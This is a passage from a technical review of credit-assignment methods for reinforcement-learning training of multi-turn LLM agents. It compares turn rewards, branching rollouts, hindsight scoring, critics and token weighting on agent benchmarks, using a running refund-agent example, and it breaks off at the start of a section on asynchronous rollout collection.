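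A positive reward can discourage the action it was meant to encourage, because GRPO compares each reward with the group's average. Suppose that on turn two, three refund attempts read the policy and earn 0.3, while the fourth makes a call from the reference solution and earns 1. The average is 0.475, so after normalisation each policy check gets an advantage of −0.58. If all four attempts read the policy, they earn the same reward and each gets an advantage of zero. In the airline data, the normalised turn advantage for a lookup was only +0.05. In failed attempts, the outcome advantage outweighed it, and Modecrua and colleagues report a total of −0.65.

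But this probably explains little of the 14-point gap. Outcome-only training also punishes lookups in failed attempts, and successful attempts make up for it. Modecrua and colleagues attribute just 5% of the gap to advantages with the wrong sign, 25% to the turn rewards spreading the learning signal over routine calls, and 70% to the learning rate, which was three times higher in the outcome-only run. They don't report runs that change these factors one at a time, so the shares are rough estimates. A low learning rate also would not usually make a model finish below its starting point, although a four-point drop could be chance in a test of 200 conversations.

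Their remedy, Iterative Reward Calibration, sets each reward from data:

1. Collect attempts and sort the turns into categories, such as lookups, errors, and calls that match the reference.
2. Measure how strongly each category's presence correlates with success.
3. Make the reward proportional to that correlation, or zero if the correlation is weak.
4. Compute the normalised advantages, check that each has the intended sign, and repeat if one doesn't.

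In practice, two or three rounds were enough. In the first analysis, of 5,952 attempts, exact matches with the reference were more frequent in successful attempts than in failed ones (68.4% against 1.3%) and kept their reward of 1. Lookups were equally frequent in both, so their reward fell from 0.3 to zero. The reward for other database changes fell from 0.1 to −0.1.

Lookups are still necessary despite their zero correlation, because the agent can't change a booking without finding it first. The zero means only that lookups don't currently distinguish good attempts from bad ones. If the agent later began to skip them, the correlation would change and the trainer would have to recalibrate. The method also needs a reference solution, and an agent could lose reward for solving the task with a different sequence of changes.

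The revised advantage formula discounts later rewards by a factor of 0.9 per turn, normalises the total, and adds the outcome advantage at a weight of 0.3:

$$A_{i,t} = \mathrm{norm}\left(\sum_{l=t}^{T-1} 0.9^{\,l-t}\, r_{i,l} + 0.9^{\,T-t} R_i\right) + 0.3\,A^O_i$$

Here $r_{i,l}$ is the reward for turn $l$. In a simulation on the recorded attempts, this removed the sign errors, but the table shows that it recovered only 2.5 of the 14 points while the old rewards stayed in place.

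The calibrated model finished 11.5 points above its starting score and 1.5 points above the outcome-only run, a margin of three conversations out of 200 between single training runs. A 4-billion-parameter model started at 63.8% and finished at 64.6% with outcome-only MT-GRPO, 57.3% with the original turn rewards and 66.7% with the calibrated ones. The 66.7% is the top of the range reported for the calibrated version, which starts at 59.1%.

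The two outcome-only runs scored 68.0% and 54.0%, even though the MT-GRPO formula that Modecrua and colleagues print is identical to GRPO's when there are no turn rewards. Either the training settings differed in some important way, or the run labelled outcome-only still had turn scores of some kind. In either case, something other than the stated method changed the score by as much as the turn rewards appeared to.

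### Attempts that meet in the same state

Group-in-Group Policy Optimization (GiGPO), from 2025, estimates credit for each turn without using turn rewards. The trainer samples a group of attempts as usual and looks for states that occur in more than one of them. For each shared state, it collects the actions the agent took there and the rewards that followed, then normalises those rewards within this smaller group. It adds the result to the advantage of the whole attempt. The method requires no extra attempts or copies of the environment.

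In the refund group, attempts 1, 2 and 4 all found the right order. Attempts 1 and 4 then read the policy, while attempt 2 refunded the wrong amount. The three attempts received rewards of 1, 0 and 0 respectively, which give advantages of +1.41, −0.71 and −0.71. Attempt 3 no longer affects the comparison because it had opened another customer's order.

But attempt 4 still gets a negative advantage for reading the policy, and it is more negative than before. Comparing attempts from the same state removes the effect of the inherited position but not the effect of later luck. With the exact chances from the example, the signal for this turn goes from −0.25 to −0.60, because the inherited +0.35 had been offsetting part of the later mistake. The signal improves only on average, with reading the policy getting +0.20, its true advantage.

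The method depends on states recurring, as they often do in a small text game or a shop with fixed pages. The agent's full history rarely recurs because the model words its reasoning differently each time, so the trainer has to match something narrower, such as the page on the screen. This can group different situations together. For example, two attempts may reach the same order page when the agent has read the refund policy in only one of them, and their chances of success would then differ before the agent's next action.

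When no state recurs, each small group has only one member, whose advantage is zero, so only GRPO's shared signal remains. An agent that writes free-form search queries or edits code will often be close to this case.

### Branching from a saved state

A trainer that can copy the environment doesn't have to wait for a state to recur. RTPO (Reverse-Turn Policy Optimization), the method of Li and colleagues, first runs one complete attempt and saves the environment before each turn. It then works backwards:

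1. Restore the state before the last turn and let the current policy continue from it $G-1$ times.
2. Subtract the average reward of these continuations from each one's reward.
3. Update the policy on the tokens of that turn only.
4. Move back one turn and repeat with the updated policy, playing every continuation through to the end.

The original attempt supplies the saved states but isn't used in the updates. Because training works backwards, the agent has already practised the later turns when it reaches an early one, so a good early decision is less likely to fail because of a later mistake. Li and colleagues prove that this procedure converges to the best policy, but the proof assumes a separate table of values for each turn. A language model uses the same weights for every turn, so an update for turn two can change what the model does on turn five. Li and colleagues acknowledge that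 the theorem doesn't cover shared weights.

If every attempt has $T$ turns, the method generates

$$T + (G-1)\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2}$$

turns, compared with $GT$ for GRPO. For ten turns and a $G$ of 8, that comes to 395 turns instead of 80. For thirty turns it is 3,285 instead of 240, or nearly 14 times as many. RTPO also makes an update at every turn, so it gets more out of each task, but it has to generate the continuations for one turn before it can start on the previous one.

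To test whether fresh continuations are worth generating, Li and colleagues compared them with continuations reused from the initial policy and corrected for the change in policy. Fresh continuations led to 30 correct answers on 103 GAIA questions, compared with 24 for reused ones, and to 15 on 100 XBench questions, compared with 8. On the 2,096 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, which often needed shorter searches, fresh continuations led to 254 correct answers and reused ones to 261.

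Even when responses start from the same point, their outcomes still depend heavily on luck in later turns. In the refund example, reading the policy succeeds 80% of the time and refunding at once succeeds 40% of the time. Separating these rates by two standard errors would take about ten continuations of each response. Most pairs of responses differ by less, so a handful of siblings gives only a rough estimate for any one turn.

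AT²PO, the method of Zong and colleagues, allocates a fixed budget more selectively. It starts with ten full attempts. In each of two rounds, it picks the six turns where the model's output was most uncertain and generates a new continuation from the history before each one. This produces a tree with 22 finished attempts. If the branches start halfway through on average, the tree uses about as many tokens as 16 separate attempts.

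The final rewards, normalised as in GRPO, then pass back up the tree. The value of a turn $n$ is a weighted average of the values of the turns $c$ that follow it,

$$V_n = \sum_c \frac{H_c}{\sum_{c'} H_{c'}}\,V_c$$

where $H_c$ is the model's average uncertainty about the tokens of turn $c$. Zong and colleagues use this value directly as the turn's advantage. The inherited position therefore stays in the signal, since they don't subtract the value of the state in which the turn began.

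Subtracting the estimated value before a turn from the estimated value after it should bring the result closer to the true advantage, $Q-V$. But in a test with Qwen3-4B on questions that need several searches, the subtraction lowered accuracy from 48.8% to 45.8%, slightly below GRPO's 46.0%. This may be because turns receive a training signal only where the tree branches. Where a turn has only one continuation, the two values are equal, so their difference is zero.

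Both methods need copies of the environment. For a search agent with a fixed index, a copy is just the text so far. For the refund agent, the trainer must restore the database and the simulated customer's side of the conversation. This wouldn't work with a real customer, who can't restart from the middle of a conversation.

### Judging turns in hindsight

HPO (Hindsight Policy Optimization), from Jiang and colleagues, gives a turn more credit if it resembles turns from successful attempts. It doesn't require copies or exact repeats.

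A small language model first converts each turn, together with its history, into a list of numbers, so that turns with similar meanings lie close together. "Find order 1182" and "look up order number 1182" would be near neighbours. The trainer then has two clouds of points: all the agent's turns, and the turns from successful attempts. It looks for a score $v$ that is as high as possible on the successful turns relative to the rest:

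$$\max_{v}\ \big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{successful turns}}[v] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{all turns}}[v]\big)$$

The scores of two turns may not differ by more than the distance between their points. This constraint makes the result a standard measure of the distance between two distributions, the Wasserstein distance, and ordinary software for computing it also returns the scores. The trainer normalises them into a turn advantage $A^S$ and mixes it with GRPO's advantage $A^E$, using a weight $\omega$:

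$$A = \frac{A^E + \omega A^S}{1+\omega}$$

Because similar turns have similar scores, evidence from one helps to judge another. Jiang and colleagues prove that the variance of the scores is at most a quarter of the squared distance between the two points that are farthest apart. In return, they accept some bias. If the embedding model treats a $60 refund and a $600 refund as the same kind of action, they lie close together, and HPO has to give them almost the same score. It can also credit habits that successful attempts happen to share.

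The extra computation takes about two seconds per training step, or 0.8% of the total. An offline version takes its successful turns from a fixed store, which the trainer fills beforehand by sampling the initial model, so it can provide some guidance even when every current attempt fails. But filling the store can take many attempts if the initial model rarely succeeds.

Hindsight can be simpler when every step has a reference label. *SOLAR-RL* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains agents for phone apps on recorded tasks. It finds the first step that departs from the reference and gives positive credit only to the valid steps before it. In attempt 4, this would credit the lookup and the policy check and penalise the announcement. The method relies heavily on the labels, and an agent that found the order by an unlisted route could be marked as failing at that step.

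### Gains over a shared advantage

RTPO, AT²PO and HPO score higher than GRPO in the published comparisons. None of these comparisons includes GiGPO, so they don't show how it ranks against the others. The ± values for HPO are the reported spread over three random seeds; the other rows have single figures. All scores are percentages.

| Method | Model | Test | GRPO | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
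| RTPO | Qwen3-8B | Eight maths and question sets | 53.7 | 61.7 |
| AT²PO | Qwen3-4B | Questions needing several searches | 46.0 | 48.8 |
| AT²PO | Qwen3-8B | Same | 48.0 | 50.2 |
| AT²PO | Qwen2.5-7B | Same | 44.5 | 45.8 |
| HPO, offline | Qwen2.5-3B | Seven question sets | 34.7 ± 1.5 | 39.2 ± 0.8 |
| HPO, offline | Qwen2.5-7B | Same | 39.5 ± 3.6 | 43.9 ± 0.3 |
| HPO, offline | Qwen2.5-3B | TextCraft, a crafting game | 81.0 | 86.0 |
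| HPO, offline | Qwen2.5-7B | Same | 87.0 | 93.0 |

RTPO's lead over GRPO is the largest, at 7.95 points, but it is hard to attribute to credit assignment. The paper's headline gain of 21.50% is the difference between the two methods' relative gains over the untrained model. The GRPO run also had the mismatch between sampling and training contexts described in the previous section, and RTPO did not. The maths tests involved little tool use. On the AIME 2024 competition problems, RTPO scored 33.3% against GRPO's 10.0% while making four tool calls in the whole test, so there were few turns to divide credit among. HotpotQA is more relevant because the agent did search, and RTPO scored 64.9% on it against GRPO's 53.4%.

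Li and colleagues also compared methods that all had the full history, which isolates credit assignment better. RTPO averaged 79.1% on four maths sets, while three other methods that use trees or turn-level updates averaged between 74.7% and 78.2%. GRPO was not one of the three. Two of the sets are AIME competitions, and RTPO came first on one and third on the other. A single AIME problem changes the score by 3.3 percentage points.

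Zong and colleagues tested AT²PO on Qwen3-4B by adding its components one at a time. A tree with random branches and GRPO's usual objective scored 45.4%, no better than plain GRPO. Computing the importance ratio once per turn instead of once per token raised the score to 47.8%. Branching at uncertain turns raised it to 48.3%, and assigning credit by turn raised it to 48.8%. That last gain, about half a point, is smaller than the difference that repeating the training run might make.

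The HPO comparison is the best evidence that turn-level credit helps, because it includes repeated runs and changes almost nothing else about GRPO. If the ± values are standard deviations, the offline version's lead at 3 billion parameters is more than four standard errors. At 7 billion, the lead is only about two, mostly because GRPO's results varied so much between seeds. Much of the benefit may come from avoiding bad runs, since Jiang and colleagues saw GRPO's reward collapse abruptly during training.

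A shared advantage works well when attempts are short and the trainer can sample more of them. Zong and colleagues compared AT²PO with DAPO on simpler questions, 43.5% of which AT²PO's agent answered after a single tool call. DAPO, which shares one advantage across the whole attempt but sampled up to three times as many attempts, came within 0.3 points of AT²PO at all three model settings. The airline results also support a shared advantage, on a longer task, as does CM2, which combined its checklist scores into one reward because finer rewards made training collapse sooner.

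A trainer can check in advance whether finer credit is likely to help by estimating the refund agent's chance of success from saved mid-task states. If the chance is about the same from most of them, GRPO's fixed baseline adds little noise, and running more attempts is probably a better use of compute. If the chance ranges from 2% after a wrong lookup to 80% after a policy check, turn-level credit has more to correct.

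## Using a critic and dividing credit among tokens

The methods in the previous section mostly estimate a turn's credit by comparing several attempts. PPO's critic can divide credit within a single attempt because it predicts the reward still to come at each point.

### From a final score to earlier signals

A critic is usually a copy of the language model that outputs one number at each position instead of probabilities for the next token. Training moves this number, $V_\phi(s_t)$, towards the reward that the attempt actually earned from that point on. The trainer then computes the temporal-difference (TD) error of each step,

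$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V_\phi(s_{t+1}) - V_\phi(s_t)$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at that step, usually zero until the end, and the value after the end is zero. In the failed refund attempt from the previous section, an accurate critic would predict 0.25, 0.60 and 0.80 before the three turns. With $\gamma$ at 1, the TD errors are +0.35, +0.20 and −0.80, which are the turns' true advantages.

Real critics are less accurate, so PPO usually adds in the later TD errors with shrinking weights. This is generalized advantage estimation (GAE):

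$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l} = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\, \hat{A}_{t+1}$$

At $\lambda = 0$, a turn's credit depends only on the critic's predictions just before and after it. At $\lambda = 1$, the critic's later predictions cancel, so the credit is the final reward minus $V_\phi(s_t)$ and includes all the randomness of later turns. The table compares an accurate critic with an untrained one that always predicts 0.25.

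| Turn | Accurate, λ = 0 | Accurate, λ = 0.95 | Accurate, λ = 1 | Untrained, λ = 0 | Untrained, λ = 0.95 | Untrained, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | +0.35 | −0.18 | −0.25 | 0 | −0.23 | −0.25 |
| Read the policy | +0.20 | −0.56 | −0.60 | 0 | −0.24 | −0.25 |
| Announce a refund without issuing it | −0.80 | −0.80 | −0.80 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

A low $\lambda$ is best if the critic is accurate, but with an untrained critic it leaves the earlier turns without any signal.

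The same formula can include rewards given during the task. Wei and colleagues put each turn's reward on the last token of that turn. Their search agent scored 1.5 points higher on average than when trained with PPO on only the final reward.

### Turns or tokens as steps of time

The index $t$ can count tokens or turns. An error signal $n$ steps away keeps a weight of $(\gamma\lambda)^n$, so for $\gamma\lambda = 0.999$,

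$$0.999^{5000} \approx 0.007, \qquad 0.999^{20} \approx 0.98$$

If the refund agent writes 5,000 tokens over 20 turns, the first token gets almost no credit for the final result when each token is a step, while the first turn gets almost full credit when each turn is a step.

This doesn't settle the choice, because a trainer can change $\lambda$. In *VETTA*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) set both $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ to 1 for tokens and 0.95 for turns. With these settings, a signal 20 turns away keeps 13% of its weight, while one 5,000 tokens away keeps all of it. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (SAO) instead sets $\lambda$ to $1 - 1/(1.5\,l)$, where $l$ is the length of the sequence. With $\gamma$ at 1, a signal then keeps about half its weight over the full length.

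*Turn-PPO* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives a different reason to use turns. Each step within a response adds one token to the text, but a single step between responses may add an entire order record. The paper argues that a critic has trouble learning both kinds of step and ends up predicting an average. Turn-PPO therefore reads the critic's prediction once per turn, just before the response, and gives the whole response one advantage.

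Turn-PPO also computes one importance ratio for the whole response, the product of its tokens' ratios. If each of 200 tokens becomes 1% more likely, that ratio is about 7.3. Turn-PPO therefore changes clipping as well as credit, so comparing it with ordinary PPO doesn't isolate the effect of either.

SAO keeps tokens as steps but skips the environment's text. After the last token of one response, the next step is the first token of the following response:

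$$\delta = r_t + \gamma V_\phi(\text{first token of next response}) - V_\phi(\text{last token of this response})$$

The order record remains in the context, but its 900 tokens no longer count as steps. The SAO paper reports that this worked better than using values for whole turns. Chen and colleagues found the opposite on some tasks. Turn-PPO reached 50.7% on the science tasks of ScienceWorld and 78.1% on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, compared with 40.6% and 35.4% for a token critic that skips observations. The different tasks may explain the disagreement, since SAO's experiments covered coding and long mathematical reasoning.

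### What a critic costs

A full-sized critic roughly doubles the memory needed for training, and its predictions aren't useful at first. SAO had to pretrain the critic extensively on recorded attempts, and *Li²SAO* (2026), a follow-up, cites this cold start as a major bottleneck. SAO updates the critic twice for every policy update so that the critic keeps up with the agent. It also freezes the critic's attention layers, because they were the main reason the critic's gradients were much larger than the policy's.

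Even a small critic often makes errors early in training. In *How Much, Then Where*, Ma, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared their critic's estimates with the results of 16 fresh continuations. The signs agreed 74–79% of the time in the first ten training steps and 88–92% of the time in steps 40 to 50. Using the estimates from the start, instead of after ten steps, lowered success by 1.1 to 1.5 percentage points in single runs.

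A critic can also be wrong about unfamiliar states. Suppose the refund agent offers a replacement for the first time, and the critic raises its prediction from 0.6 to 0.9. With a low $\lambda$, the offer gets credit of about +0.3 even if the customer then rejects it. The critic learns from the failure, but the policy may already be more likely to repeat the offer.

In return, SAO can learn from one attempt per task. On SWE-bench Verified it reached 29.8%, compared with 27.0% for GRPO with the same clipping rule and batch size. With 500 test tasks, that difference is only about one standard error. SAO's lead of about four points on each of four maths sets is more convincing.

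The critic may not need to be large. VETTA's critic keeps only the first two of the model's 28 layers. This cut its median time per training step from 152 seconds to 20 on the household tasks of ALFWorld, and from 92 to 8 on WebShop. Success was also higher than with all 28 layers. Both environments have fairly compact states, so two layers might not be enough for a coding agent's long history.

### VETTA's two value estimates

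VETTA estimates one value before each response and another before each token within it. Two small output layers share the same critic, and each learns from its own GAE targets. The method subtracts the average token advantage within a response, then adds the remainder to the turn's advantage:

$$A_{k,j} = A_k^{\mathrm{turn}} + \alpha\left(A_{k,j}^{\mathrm{tok}} - \frac{1}{L_k}\sum_{i=1}^{L_k} A_{k,i}^{\mathrm{tok}}\right)$$

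Here $k$ is the turn, $j$ is the token, $L_k$ is the number of tokens the agent wrote in that turn, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the token part. This centring keeps the response's average credit equal to the turn's advantage.

Suppose a three-token response has a turn advantage of +0.20, and the critic's values before the tokens are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.8. If the attempt succeeds, the token advantages are 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2. Subtracting their mean of 0.5 leaves +0.2, +0.1 and −0.3. With $\alpha$ at 1, adding these to the turn advantage gives final credits of +0.4, +0.3 and −0.1.

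If the attempt fails, the token advantages are −0.3, −0.4 and −0.8, and centring again gives +0.2, +0.1 and −0.3. The centred values are the same because, with $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ set to 1 for tokens, every token in the response gets the same reward, which centring removes. VETTA's division of credit within a turn therefore depends only on the critic's predictions, although the attempt's result still affects the turn's advantage.

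The next table gives success rates in per cent. The "one-level critic" column shows the higher of the Turn-PPO and token-critic results. The Sokoban agent is a 3-billion-parameter vision model, and the others have 7 billion parameters.

| Benchmark | GRPO | GiGPO | One-level critic | VETTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 77.6 | 90.2 | 94.3 (turn) | 95.5 |
| WebShop | 66.1 | 75.2 | 74.8 (token) | 76.0 |
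| Sokoban, sparse rewards | 28.7 | 63.8 | 78.1 (turn) | 84.9 |
| Sokoban, dense rewards | 60.9 | 47.7 | 78.7 (turn) | 80.7 |
| ScienceWorld | 38.1 | 40.2 | 50.7 (turn) | 52.2 |

VETTA's lead over the one-level critics is small except on Sokoban with sparse rewards. Chen and colleagues repeated the sampling at test time but not the training, so the reported spreads don't show how much results would vary between training runs. VETTA also used a shallower critic than the one-level methods, and its $\alpha$ varied by benchmark: 1 on ALFWorld and Sokoban, 3 on WebShop and 0.25 on ScienceWorld.

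An experiment on WebShop with a 1.5-billion-parameter model tests the combination more directly:

| Credit given to the policy | Success, critic learns both values | Success, critic learns one value |
|---|---|---|
| Turn only | 59.8 | 68.0 |
| Token only | 67.4 | 44.8 |
| Turn plus three times token | 55.0 | |
| Turn plus three times centred token | 72.8 | |

Centring scored 17.8 points higher than direct addition, but at this strength of direct addition the token average outweighs the turn's advantage, so a comparison with $\alpha$ at 1 would be fairer. The best turn-only version trails VETTA by 4.8 points, though its task score, which gives credit for partly correct purchases, is slightly higher. Changing only what the critic learned shifted the token-only result by 22.6 points, so any single comparison from this table is weak evidence.

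### How averaging the loss affects long responses

Even if the critic assigns credit by turn, the update changes the probabilities of individual tokens. The simplest method gives every token in a response the turn's full advantage. This matches the exact policy gradient because the log-probability of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities.

How the trainer averages also affects how much each turn counts. If it averages over all the tokens in a batch, a 400-token response receives 20 times the total weight of a 20-token response with equal credit. The refund agent's long deliberation could therefore outweigh the short call that issues the refund. Averaging within each response first gives both responses the same total weight, but each token in the short response then counts 20 times as much as each token in the long one.

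Longer responses also carry more total weight in the exact gradient, so the 20-fold difference is not in itself an error. The size of the gradient grows more slowly than the number of tokens. If the tokens' gradients are unrelated and similar in size, the 400-token response's combined gradient is only about $\sqrt{20} \approx 4.5$ times as large as the short response's. Averaging within responses reverses this, making the short response's gradient the larger one by the same factor.

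GRPO's objective from the first section instead averages over the tokens within each attempt, so each token in a longer failed attempt gets a smaller penalty. If the agent writes 2,000 tokens in a failed attempt, each one gets a tenth of the penalty it would get if the agent had written 200.

### A fixed amount of credit for each command

FACTOR, the method of Ma and colleagues, first decides how much credit a command deserves and then divides it among the command's tokens. The reasoning before the command keeps the advantage of the whole attempt. The credit for command $t$ is a TD error,

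$$A_t^\star = r_t + \tilde{V}(x_{t+1}) - \tilde{V}(x_t)$$

where $x_t$ is the history before the command. The method sets the first value to the baseline $b$ and the last to zero, so the credits always add up to $R-b$. In the failed refund attempt, accurate values would give +0.35, +0.20 and −0.80. If the critic instead predicted 0.4 and 0.7 after the first two turns, the credits would be +0.15, +0.30 and −0.70. Both sets add up to −0.25, so conserving the total doesn't guarantee a correct division.

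To train the critic, FACTOR restores up to two saved states from each attempt and runs four short continuations from each state. This requires 3.5 times as many interactions with the environment as the comparison method, SERL, but only 1.25 times as much time.

To divide credit within a command, a frozen copy of the policy reads the environment's reply and recomputes the probability of each token. Let $\Delta_{t,j}$ be the token's log-probability with the reply visible minus its log-probability without it. The token's share and final credit are

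$$s_{t,j} = \operatorname{sign}(A_t^\star)\,\mathrm{clip}(\Delta_{t,j}, -3, 3)$$

$$q_{t,j} = \frac{1-\eta}{L_t} + \eta\,\frac{e^{s_{t,j}}}{\sum_i e^{s_{t,i}}}, \qquad C_{t,j} = L_t\, q_{t,j}\, A_t^\star$$

where $L_t$ is the number of tokens in the command. The shares add up to 1, so the average credit of the tokens is always $A_t^\star$. Suppose a four-token refund call has a credit of +0.20, and the reply makes only the amount more likely, by a factor of three. With $\eta$ at 0.5, the amount gets +0.30 and each other token gets about +0.17. FACTOR uses these unequal shares only in steps 11 to 49 of its 150 training steps, with $\eta$ falling towards zero, and then returns to equal shares.

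The loss is averaged over the tokens in each command, then over commands. Compared with averaging over all command tokens at once, this raised FACTOR's success by 1.7 to 3.8 points and SERL's by 1.3 to 2.4. SERL also uses the environment's reply to weight tokens, but its weights can change the total credit.

Ma and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model three times with each method. The last four rows of the table show FACTOR with one part changed. Scores are success rates in per cent.

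| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75.4 | 64.3 | 35.5 |
| SERL | 89.8 | 80.0 | 44.7 |
| FACTOR | 92.0 | 82.4 | 48.9 |
| Equal credit for every command | 89.9 | 80.5 | 45.4 |
| Command credits shuffled | 90.8 | 82.5 | 44.9 |
| Equal credit within each command | 92.2 | 80.8 | 46.8 |
| Token shares from a shuffled command | 90.3 | 80.7 | 45.6 |

FACTOR beat SERL in all nine pairs of runs with the same seed and benchmark. It still led by 1.6 to 3.6 points when SERL trained longer to match FACTOR's computing time.

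Giving every command equal credit lowered success by 1.9 to 3.5 points, but this also shrinks the updates, because it divides the attempt's advantage by the number of commands. On ScienceWorld, where the attempt's advantage is its reward of 0 or 1, commands in failed attempts get no credit. Shuffling the credits is a cleaner test because it preserves their sizes. Shuffling lowered success by 4.0 points on ScienceWorld and 1.2 on ALFWorld but did not lower it on WebShop, so assigning credit to the right command seems to matter most on long tasks.

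The division of credit among tokens within a command had less effect. Equal shares scored slightly higher on ALFWorld and 1.6 and 2.1 points lower on the other two benchmarks. Token shares taken from shuffled commands scored below equal shares on all three, which suggests that a bad division can be worse than an equal one.

### More weight on uncertain command tokens

ActFocus, from He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Resolving Action Bottleneck*, leaves the advantages as they are and changes how much each token counts. In eight model and task combinations, commands made up only 3% to 15% of the text the agent wrote, and the rest was reasoning. ActFocus gives each reasoning token a weight of 0.1 and each command token a weight based on its "energy":

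$$E_j = -\log \sum_{v} e^{f_{j,v}}, \qquad w_j = 1 + \beta\,\mathrm{sigmoid}\left(\frac{E_j - \mu_E}{\sigma_E}\right)$$

Here $f_{j,v}$ is the raw score that a frozen copy of the starting model gives to possible next token $v$. The mean $\mu_E$ and standard deviation $\sigma_E$ cover all command tokens in the batch, and $\beta$ is 0.5. The loss divides by the sum of the weights. If commands make up 4% of the text, ActFocus raises their share of the total weight to about a third.

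He et al. treat high energy as a sign of uncertainty. But energy isn't purely a measure of uncertainty, because adding the same number to every token's raw score changes the energy without changing any token's probability.

They first examined Sokoban tasks where the agent's results varied between attempts. The energy of the command tokens had a correlation of 0.54 with this variation, while the energy of the reasoning tokens had almost none. Command energy therefore helps to identify tasks with mixed results. Reasoning may still have a substantial effect on the result, because averaging over hundreds of reasoning tokens can hide the few that matter.

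In the table, each cell gives the success rate with equal weights, then with ActFocus.

| Task and model | PPO, final | GRPO, best | GRPO, final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, 3B | 26.2 → 37.5 | 17.8 → 23.2 | 0.0 → 23.2 |
| Frozen Lake, 3B | 16.6 → 27.0 | 26.2 → 19.1 | 12.5 → 6.8 |
| Sudoku, 1.5B | 81.2 → 95.7 | 70.9 → 80.9 | 15.8 → 79.5 |
| WebShop, 3B | 22.7 → 36.7 | 44.9 → 51.6 | 14.1 → 51.6 |

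ActFocus also improved PPO's final score in all four tests with smaller models. With GRPO, much of the final gain came from avoiding a late drop in performance. The gains at the best checkpoint were only 5 to 10 points. ActFocus did worse on Frozen Lake, where moves have random results.

On WebShop with PPO, equal weights for all command tokens gave 29.7%, and energy weighting raised this to 36.7%. With 256 test tasks, the seven-point gap is about 1.7 standard errors, and the paper reports one run per setting. It also lists a best score of 30.5% for the energy-weighted run, which can't be right if the final score was 36.7%. If 30.5% is the correct figure, energy weighting added only 0.8 points. Raising $\beta$ from 0.5 to 1 gave 39.8%, but raising it to 2 gave 25.4%, so the result is sensitive to $\beta$.

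### Whether to divide credit within a turn

The refund tool responds to the call as a whole, so its result doesn't show separately how useful the order number or the amount was. Like sharing one advantage across a whole attempt, giving every token in a turn the same credit is correct on average, provided the turn's advantage is correct on average.

Dividing credit among tokens can still reduce noise. In a 400-token response, the choice between $60 and $600 may matter more than all the other tokens combined, and uniform credit adds random updates from hundreds of less important tokens. Ma and colleagues tested this by replacing tokens in commands that had received positive credit. Replacing the tokens with the largest shares of the credit lowered the reward by 13.7 points more than replacing those with the smallest. This result supports the method's ranking of tokens, although important words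 such as verbs and object names may get large shares for other reasons.

However, the decisive token may be in the agent's reasoning rather than in the call. If the agent has already settled on a $60 refund while reasoning, it will almost certainly put that amount in the call, so the gradient for the amount is close to zero. Giving the call more weight then has little effect, while giving the reasoning less weight weakens training where the agent made the decision. He and colleagues found that some training on reasoning is necessary. On WebShop, a reasoning weight of 0.3 worked best, and a weight of zero eventually made performance collapse.

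Token weights can also introduce bias. Energy depends on the text before a token, so it changes the size of the average update at that position but not its direction. FACTOR's shares depend on the token the agent chose and on the later reply, so they can change the direction too.

The ablations give stronger support for assigning separate credit to each turn than for dividing credit within a turn, especially on long tasks. They don't show that one token-level method is generally best, because each paper uses a different critic, loss and comparison method. Someone training the refund agent could start with uniform credit within each turn and read the agent's failed attempts. Extra weight on the call's arguments addresses the mistake if the agent settled on $60 in its reasoning but wrote $600 in the call, but not if it had already settled on $600.

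## Collecting attempts while the model is being updated

Every method of dividing credit requires finished attempts, and producing them takes most of the time in agent training. A trainer can save much of that time by generating attempts while updating the model, but the attempts then come from an older policy.

### Waiting for the slowest attempt

Suppose the refund agent makes four attempts at once, each on its own processor. They take 3, 4, 5 and 20 minutes, and a fifth processor then needs 4 minutes for the update. In a synchronous system, the timeline looks like this:

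| Minutes | 0–3 | 3–4 | 4–5 | 5–20 | 20–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt 1 | Runs | Idle | Idle | Idle | Idle |
| Attempt 2 | Runs | Runs | Idle | Idle | Idle |
| Attempt 3 | Runs | Runs | Runs | Idle | Idle |
| Attempt 4 | Runs | Runs | Runs | Runs | Idle |
| Update | Idle | Idle | Idle | Idle | Runs |

The first four processors work for 32 of their 96 minutes, and the fifth works for 4 of its 24.

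An asynchronous system starts a new attempt whenever one finishes and updates the model whenever it has a full batch. If quick attempts average four minutes, the first three processors finish about 15 quick attempts while attempt 4 is still running. That is enough for three updates with batches of four.

Overlapping rollouts with updates helps less when one takes much longer than the other. In *PEARL*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on SWE-bench coding tasks with 32 GPUs for rollouts and eight for updates. Rollouts still took 81.8% of the run time, about 4.5 times as long as updates, so perfect overlap would make training only 1.22 times as fast (5.5/4.5).

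Adding GPUs also shortened rollouts only slightly. Going from 16 to 24 rollout GPUs cut rollout time by 10.3%, and going to 32 cut another 8.9% of the original time. The extra GPUs hold more copies of the model, and each copy has to read all its weights to generate a token, however few attempts it is handling. Zhu and colleagues estimate that even with unlimited rollout GPUs, a batch would take 216 seconds to generate and 164 seconds to train on, so the training GPUs would be idle about a quarter of the time.

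Their system uses idle training GPUs for rollouts. It also switches between shared and separate GPUs for reading new text and generating tokens as the load changes, because reading a long tool reply interrupts generation for other attempts on the same GPU. With the same supply of GPUs, its throughput was up to 27% higher than a comparison system's for Qwen3-8B and up to 36% higher for a 30-billion-parameter model.

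Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured a larger gain from asynchronous training in *MOLT*. On 16 GPUs, 12,000 updates of a 1.5-billion-parameter model took 68.55 hours instead of 164.77, a 2.40-fold speed-up. Halfway through, average accuracy on five maths benchmarks was almost the same, at 48.80% for asynchronous training and 48.91% for synchronous. If both runs divided the GPUs in the same way, collecting attempts during updates could at most have doubled the speed, so part of the gain must come from no longer waiting for the slowest attempt. The tests were maths problems, so the speed-up could be quite different for an agent with slow tools.

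### Fast tasks crowd out slow ones

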